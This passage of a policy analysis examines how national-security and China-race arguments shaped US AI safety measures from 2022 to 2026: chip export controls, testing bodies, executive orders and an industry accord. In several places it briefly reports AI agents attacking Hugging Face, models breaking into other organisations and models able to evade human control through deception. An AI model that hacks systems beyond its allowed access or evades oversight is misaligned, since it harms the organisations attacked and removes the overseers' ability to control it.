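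Voters also had other reasons to punish Republicans. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. The researchers in TPM found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates after controlling for party, ideology and background, but they claimed only that the issue may have contributed. Democratic candidates did treat the issue as a way to win votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres.

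In an AP-NORC survey in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also describes a new group called Irreplaceable, which in December launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, is one of its three chairs. The caucus's founders still promised to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

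### How much credit the arguments deserve

The events of 2026 don't show that advocates could have left China out all along, because the world had changed more than the arguments had. In 2023 the warnings about extinction that Blumenthal heard were predictions. By July 2026 Lieu could cite an attack on a real company and a model so good at hacking that the government had shut it down. The bills were drafted too early for the Hugging Face breach to have prompted them, but the alarm over Anthropic's models that spring could have.

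Public anger was also new. Nat Purser, AVERI's policy director, told AP that she had become more optimistic about federal rules because the public was paying attention and states were passing laws. Neither change depends on how advocates talk to congressional staff. This counts against both sides of the dispute, since an advocate who used the China argument would also have found Congress more receptive in 2026 than in 2023.

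The state laws may be the best evidence that safety rules can pass without appeals to a foreign rival. Trahan's summary lists the frontier safety statutes her bill was meant to displace, in California, New York and Illinois. State legislators don't make foreign policy, so advocates there have less need to argue about China. But for the same reason, the state laws are little evidence of how Congress would have responded to arguments that left China out.

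The Kill Switch Act is the clearest federal case. Its sponsors named no rival country and drew support from both parties for restraining American companies. The bill is still plainly a security measure. The Homeland Security Department would run it, the director of national intelligence would advise on emergency orders, and officials would consider cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities when deciding whom to cover. The bill is therefore evidence that advocates did not need the China-race argument, but not that they could do without a security argument.

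The two safety bills were still in committee when lawmakers from both parties were trying to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, with the support of the Republican speaker and the House Democratic leader. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent had helped their effort. Even so, the contrast suggests that concern about China could still move Congress faster than concern about losing control of AI, at least when the proposal was to restrict China and not American developers.

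The new majorities may change that, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. AP also found no clear consensus on what to put in a bill. Incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

| Case | Main argument | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement and hearings, 2023 | Extinction, with misuse and some China at the hearings | Senate subcommittee, Schumer's forums | A bipartisan framework and a roadmap; no law |
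| Private briefings, 2023 to 2025 | Extinction | Congressional staff; British lawmakers | Sympathy in Washington, with few plans to act; over 100 supporters in Britain |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Loss of control, misuse, jobs and civil liberties | The Senate | Referred to committee |
| Campaign against the state-law moratorium, 2025 | State powers, children, artists | The Senate | Won 99 to 1, which left state laws in place |
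| Bannon letter, May 2026 | Human control over technology | Trump | Voluntary reviews, which officials had already planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Loss of control and national security, with no rival named | The House | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk and American leadership | The House | In committee; Trahan rewriting it |

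## What policy the access produced

Arguing from national security got AI safety advocates meetings, jobs and money. Whether it also got them safety policy depends on what the government did next. Between October 2022 and December 2026 it adopted, or came close to adopting, nine measures or groups of measures that rested at least partly on security arguments. They differ so much that it helps to put the same four questions to each:

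- What does it oblige anybody to do? Several of the nine oblige nobody.
- Does it act on misuse, on loss of control, or only on China's ability to build and run powerful AI?
- Was it in force in early December 2026?
- How far did advocates cause it? Their part was large if they, or people from the institutions around them, helped to shape the measure from inside. It was small if they only supported something that others were already pushing through.

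Answers to the last question are judgements, since nobody can rerun 2022 with different people in the White House.

### Chip controls, from 2022 to the H200

The Commerce Department's rule of October 7, 2022 has had the largest effects of the nine policies. It required American companies, and many foreign ones that rely on American technology, to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips, or equipment for making them, to China. The department cited China's armed forces, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons.

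The rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculation speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection limit and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed under the new limit.

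Trump's officials tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 they told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In July they agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

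The licence requirement remains in force, but what it prevents depends on who grants the licences, and it targets only Chinese capability. The advocates played a large part in the original rule, at least on the evidence of Ben Buchanan and of the reporting about his colleagues from CSET, but a smaller part in what came later. By 2025 the people who had fought for the controls inside the White House had left it, and a company with access to the president could undo much of their work without anyone repealing the rule.

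### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The controls also had a gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included a data centre in Malaysia that bought the chips itself and rented time on them to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

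On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap, effective three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, and so does access through a middleman. An operator also needs permission to start renting chips already in place to a Chinese company. Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

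Twelve million TPP is the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to the news site TechCrunch. Running nonstop in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need more than four years to do the 10²⁶ operations at which a developer's duties under the FRONTIER Act would begin. The limit is therefore low enough to catch anyone renting chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Exporters can still apply for a licence, and officials will decide case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The department that now wants this limit had earlier approved the sale of more than 750,000 chips.

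The rule gives operators that already serve Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and it exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Officials also used the rule to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 Biden measure that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and that Trump's officials had never enforced. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, which will surprise many of the companies that built data centres for that purpose.

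Advocates had little visible part in the rule's timing or drafting. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and said its purpose was to protect technology that others could use against American national security. The announcement did not mention the safety of AI systems. Lawyers had waited a long time for a rule like this, so that month's Nvidia scandal did not create it. But the rule came out four days after Huang resigned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that people in Washington were then predicting that Congress would scrutinize the administration intensely.

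### The chip bills and the Nvidia scandal

Congress was meanwhile trying to limit the department's freedom to grant licences. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. As introduced, the bill required the department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to China, and let Congress block a sale by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

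The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of controlled equipment when that use seriously threatens national security. The November rule lets officials control only where a chip goes and what its owner does with it, while the act would let them control the rental itself. The Senate still has to pass the bill, and advocates seem to have played a small part in it.

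By mid-July, more than three months before the Nvidia scandal, the OVERWATCH Act's Senate sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, had got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But the previous year suggests that the chip bills were not certain to pass without the scandal. In 2025 Banks championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators took the measure out of the final defence bill. The hard part is the last stage, when House and Senate leaders settle on one text and the White House makes its final requests.

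During the last stage, on October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and faced allegations of helping restricted ones reach China. Huang admitted an affair with her, resigned on November 12 and returned to his job on November 23, after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues write that his return added momentum to the push for chip limits in the defence bill.

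On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the negotiators needed. He did so shortly before he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes three measures in the package:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop American chipmakers from selling chips of the calibre of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access.
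- The MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands sell to China. American officials would negotiate with allied governments before imposing the controls on their companies.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

None of this was law when Scott approved it, though Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't have Blackwell chips, so the OVERWATCH ban would mostly prevent him from changing his mind, as he did over the H20.

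The November push for chip limits came from the scandal, not from safety lobbying. A similar proposal had failed the year before against the same company and the same White House, and the most obvious difference this time was the alleged spy. Advocates did support chip limits, but Amodei endorsed three chip bills only at the end of November, when the scandal had been in the news for a month. Banks is a China hawk, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, summed them up as keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from China.

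### A reporting duty that lasted about a year

Biden's October 2023 order on AI comes closest to what the advocates had wanted. Section 4.2 required companies to give the Commerce Department the safety test results that Buchanan described, and to report on the training and security of their most powerful models and who held the finished models. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was lower, at 10²³. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they assembled.

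The federal order, which rested on a Korean War defence power, addressed loss of control as well as misuse. Its definition of the models it covered listed three dangers and did not mention China. Two were help with weapons of mass destruction and help with powerful cyberattacks, and the third was a system that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

People around the advocates also helped write the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, by then run by Jason Matheny, had played a key role in drafting it. The advocates therefore had a large part in the order, and it supports the practical defence better than any other entry.

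In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun to compel the reports that President Biden's executive order required from developers of the most powerful AI models. In September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The national security memorandum that Biden signed on October 24, 2024 was broader and bound only the government. It combined all three versions of the security argument. Intelligence agencies were to help protect AI companies from foreign spies so that the United States would stay ahead of China. To guard against misuse and loss of control, the AI Safety Institute was to seek, within 180 days, voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. Its testers were to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with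 biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious behaviour on its own or automate the development of other models that could. The institute met the target early, testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart before the end of 2024.

The memorandum's current status is unclear. It grew out of Biden's order on AI, and three days after revoking that order, Trump told his officials to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under it that conflicted with his own policy. But the memorandum's main safety provision, a single office where companies bring new models for testing, survived under another name.

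### The testing centre

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days after the 2023 executive order and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit to research it. No other federal appointment gave an alignment researcher so direct a role. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

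In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was attacking the kind of argument advocates had relied on, yet he kept the centre for national security reasons. It would continue voluntary tests and concentrate on "demonstrable risks". He named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, which Biden's order and memorandum had both included. Lutnick also gave the centre work unrelated to safety, such as tracking international competition in AI and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

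In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as the institute's core mission "under a new name" and credited lawmakers of both parties, the industry and the public. The testing did continue. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what a model was capable of. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the priorities of Lutnick and the White House.

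Trump revoked Biden's order, but the office that tested models for safety survived as a security office, which defenders of the security argument can cite as strong evidence. But the companies' own wishes may also explain its survival. The office would test their models but could not stop a release, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the office more money.

The centre had little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a tenth of the computing cost that would bring a single system under the AI Kill Switch Act. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law, with $20 million a year until 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody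 yet knew what the centre needed.

By November the US centre for AI safety was in worse shape. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April had lost the job within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun to ask why. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

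The centre's independence was also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report, said in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. The White House had finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but still had not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

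Some people thought the move would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and it still may. But advocates wanted a testing body partly so that outsiders could learn what frontier models do, and the security argument gives officials a ready reason to withhold that information.

### The 2025 action plan

Trump published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in technology. Much of the plan was about building data centres and removing regulations, but it also included three provisions of the kind AI safety advocates wanted.

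The plan made CAISI the lead office for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. It also proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund work on understanding what happens inside AI models and on keeping them under control. This research proposal was the plan's one clear response to loss of control.

On biosecurity, the officials turned to the companies that make DNA to order. Someone who uses an AI model to design a dangerous virus still has to obtain the genetic material, so a company that checks its orders for known pathogens and verifies its customers can stop an attack that the model's developer failed to prevent. The plan would require every institution with federal research money to buy from companies that make these checks, and the officials wanted the requirement enforced, not just promised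 by the buyer.

A plan is not binding, though, and agencies have to carry it out through grants, contracts and rules. In May 2025 Trump had already ordered a revised framework for DNA screening within 90 days, and his officials missed that deadline.

It is hard to judge how much the advocates influenced the plan. Dean Ball, its main staff drafter, had opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024, so the safety provisions didn't depend on an advocate taking part in the drafting. But "control", as the plan uses it, is a term from alignment research, and the Biden administration had done more to establish testing for biological and cyber misuse than any other part of the advocates' programme. Advocates had helped make these ideas familiar enough for others to adopt.

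### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

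The accord's wording covers loss of control more directly than anything since Biden's order. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main passages. The companies promised to watch the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise covers what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. The four commitments don't mention China.

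The accord's commitments are also unenforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company chooses who examines it and the signatories work out the standards together. Meeting to do so carries a legal risk, because plaintiffs had already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On legislation, the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Biden had obtained voluntary promises from many of the same companies in 2023, and three years of access to Washington had produced another set of them.

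Advocates influenced the accord mainly through Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for outside evaluators two weeks earlier. But the AP reports that Trump changed course after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and the companies had spent the summer disclosing cyberattacks by their own models. Trump had been hearing about the race with China for years, but these warnings were about loss of control and were backed by incidents. The promises he made in response required very little of the companies.

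### The ledger

| Measure | What it obliges | Acts on | In force in early December 2026 | Advocates' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip controls, as later changed | A licence to ship advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Chinese capability | Yes, but officials approved large sales of the H200 | Large at the start, small since 2025 |
| November 2026 rule on overseas data centres | A licence where a Chinese company would get remote use of more than about 750 top chips | Chinese capability | Yes; existing operators have until February 2027 | Small |
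| AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | A ban on selling the best chips to China, limits on tools, tracking of chips | Chinese capability | No; cleared for the defence bill | Small; the Nvidia scandal drove the final push |
| Remote Access Security Act | A licence for some remote use of controlled equipment | Chinese capability | No; passed by the House | Small |
| Reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Misuse and loss of control | No; revoked in January 2025 | Large |
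| October 2024 national security memorandum | Testing and security work by federal agencies | All three | Unclear | Moderate |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI and CAISSI | Nothing; companies volunteer | Misuse and foreign models; loss of control until 2025 | Yes, with $10 million and no permanent head | Large at the start, small in its survival |
| Testing, research and biosecurity in the 2025 action plan | Nothing until agencies act | Mostly misuse, with some research on control | As a plan | Indirect |
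| September 2026 accord | Nothing enforceable | Misuse and loss of control | Yes, as a promise | Moderate, through Anthropic |

The only measures in the table that still bind companies are chip controls. The measures that deal with misuse or loss of control are voluntary or have ended. Even the 2026 order that shut down two of Anthropic's models was based on export law. Whether the access produced much safety policy therefore depends mostly on whether slowing China's chip supply counts as safety policy.

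### Is slowing China's chip supply safety policy?

Supporters can argue for chip controls without any hostility to China. The controls give American companies a longer lead, which they could use for testing. The controls also limit how many copies of a powerful system anyone in China can run at once, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that large numbers of agents working together are dangerous in themselves. If a Chinese company lost control of its system, the system would do less damage with fewer chips.

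The controls may also help governments verify a future agreement. To comply with the November rule, exporters must find out who uses the computing power in foreign data centres, and the Chip Security Act would add a way to locate the chips. Governments that wanted to verify a limit on training runs, as Brundage and Werner propose, would need much the same information. Chipmakers had objected that tracking was untested and might be impossible. That objection looks much weaker since Nvidia announced, on the Monday before Huang's hearing, that it would require some of its overseas customers to install software that can report where its processors are.

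Chip export controls restrict other countries, but the accidents so far have come from American companies, which can buy as many chips as they can afford. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations.

The controls may even help American companies go faster. Banks wrote the GAIN AI Act so that American customers would be served before Chinese ones, and at the December hearing Huang agreed that the best chips should go to American companies. If chips are scarce, those that China can't buy will run in American data centres. The controls then change which country uses the computing power more than how much of it goes into frontier AI.

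In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to control American communications satellites as if they were weapons. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He expects the same to happen with chips, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Shipment counts are weak evidence of quality, and he is arguing for winning the race by selling more chips, not for safety. The MATCH Act is also meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking by keeping the best tools out of the country. But his point should worry anyone who values the tracking, because American rules can't be used to locate Chinese chips.

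Beijing's reaction also matters. When the three chip measures moved into the defence bill in July, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government that feels threatened is less likely to share what its companies learn about dangerous models, though chips are only one of its many disputes with Washington.

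On balance, the chip controls could support safety policy, but the federal government has done little to use them that way. They have probably lengthened the American lead, and they are beginning to create records of who uses large amounts of computing power. The lead could serve safety if Washington also told American developers to use some of it for safety work, and the records could help if Washington used them to check an agreement with Beijing. Washington did a little of this from October 2023 to January 2025, when it made the leading companies report their safety tests while restricting chip exports to China. Since then, some states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the federal government has asked developers for promises.

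The administration did not protect the lead for its own sake either. Officials approved the sale of 880,000 chips to China, which they would hardly have done if they had seen its chip shortage as time to make AI safe.

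## How the China argument was used against safety rules

Like AI safety advocates, technology companies and their investors have used the race with China to make their case. Since 2018 they have argued that new rules, first on privacy and later on AI safety, would weaken America in that race. In May 2026 this argument helped delay an order on testing frontier models that Trump had been about to sign.

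Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced much of this lobbying in a paper that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites as *When the chips are down*. One of the four summarised their work for Transformer, which Hashim edits. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the summary comes from people close to one side of the dispute. Anyone can check the testimony, advertisements and company submissions they quote, but their inferences about motive need more caution.

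### The argument in the industry's hands

In 2018, senators called Mark Zuckerberg to testify about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He told them that if they restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who work under different rules.

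Others used the China argument to ask for money. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

At the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, China also served as an example of bad regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of those hearings, describes how industry witnesses tied American values to unconstrained AI development and a number of senators then took up the connection. One speaker warned the committee against "adopting the Chinese model approach". Zuckerberg had made a different argument, that American rules would help China as a rival, but a lobbyist can use either one against a safety bill.

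Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, said that officials he met in Washington favoured regulating AI until he brought up China, and then began to talk about how "we need to beat the Chinese". Responsible Statecraft reported his account before the 2024 election. An investor may overrate his own persuasiveness, but he was describing particular conversations. Hashim told the same magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". That is weaker evidence, since he was inferring that the argument works from lobbyists' continued use of it.

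The China argument had its first large test in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

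It is unclear how much the warning about China contributed to the veto. According to Responsible Statecraft, the bill's opponents also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and he did not mention China. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The campaign may therefore have helped replace a testing requirement with a disclosure requirement, but it didn't stop California from regulating.

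In January 2025 the White House took up the argument. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the model proved Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the order had only required developers to report to the government. R1 was good evidence that Chinese developers were close behind, but it didn't show that the reporting had slowed anyone down.

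The argument soon became a regular part of the industry's lobbying. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's action plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in its first three grants, to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global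 AI superiority".

People outside the industry and the Republican Party also use the argument. In May 2026 Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, said he wanted to guard against dehumanising decisions to kill. But he worried that if Americans had to keep a person in control of a weapon and the Chinese didn't, the Chinese weapon would win every time, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Beyer was describing a battlefield, where a slower weapon may well lose, but his reasoning applies less well to a company that delays releasing a new model while officials test it.

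By 2026 some lobbyists were suggesting that supporters of regulation were doing China's work. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the American Edge Project's Doug Kelly said that Chinese propagandists wanted Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". In late June OpenAI reported that people in China had used its models for covert campaigns to influence American debates about AI. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, presented this as proof that Beijing had interfered. China may well be running such campaigns, but Americans who oppose a nearby data centre mostly give local reasons.

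### Mythos and the order Trump postponed

Cyberattacks brought the Trump administration close to regulating frontier models. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at hacking to release widely, and shared it only with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies. Kahn reports that the White House then cited national security to stop Anthropic from adding more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government, but officials examined its expansion less closely. The government was in effect licensing one company's model without written rules.

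Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order to set up a regular process, which some wanted to make compulsory. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) shows that by May 8 the draft did not require government approval.

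The agencies also argued over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, which already had agreements with the largest companies, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. A former official told CyberScoop that the companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests, and that the agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves. The day before the planned signing, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the order would put off deciding what to do when a model did badly.

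The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the afternoon of May 21. It cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the planned order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. On June 2 he privately signed an order with the same title.

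### The draft and the signed order

The leaked draft appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and the signed text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | May draft | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Praises American leadership and refuses "overly burdensome regulation" | Same |
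| 2(a) to (c). Government networks | Agencies strengthen their own cyber defences within 30 days | Same |
| 2(d). Clearinghouse | The Treasury sets up a voluntary body with industry to find and fix software flaws | Same |
| 3. Consultation | Includes the director of NIST | Includes the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
| 3(a). Which models count | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of cyber capabilities | Same |
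| 3(b). Early access | Developers may give the government a model up to 90 days before they release it to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days |
| 3(b). Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | Same |
| 3(c). Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing | Same, word for word |
| 4. Crime | Prosecutors give priority to hacking with AI | Same |

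The remaining differences are copy-edits, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". In its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR also counted two notable changes, the shorter window and the commerce secretary's new role.

In both texts, the window runs until the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies, who could use it to find flaws in their own systems. A participating company might therefore wait longer than 30 or 90 days before selling the model to the public. Much of the press said instead that the window would run until the model's public release.

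The licensing clause is also weaker than it sounds, because it says only that nothing in section 3 authorises a system like the one for new drugs. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, wrongly describes both texts as explicitly forbidding such a system. The clause can't bind a future president, and it does not take away powers that officials have under other laws, such as the export law on which the later directive on Anthropic's models rested. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would go on making such decisions case by case.

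The order doesn't address loss of control. The misuse argument had persuaded officials to act only on hacking, the kind of misuse that had just alarmed them. The NSA's test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order wouldn't cover a model that was good at helping people make biological weapons, or one that evaded its developer, unless it was also good at hacking.

### Who lobbied, and for what

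Most accounts agree that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised Trump, played the largest part in the postponement, but they differ on the details. Kahn reports that Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he wouldn't oppose it. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that he raised industry concerns with Trump on Wednesday night, while Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a call on Thursday morning that one official said came "unbeknownst to anybody". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks may have made his case to Trump both on Wednesday night and on Thursday morning.

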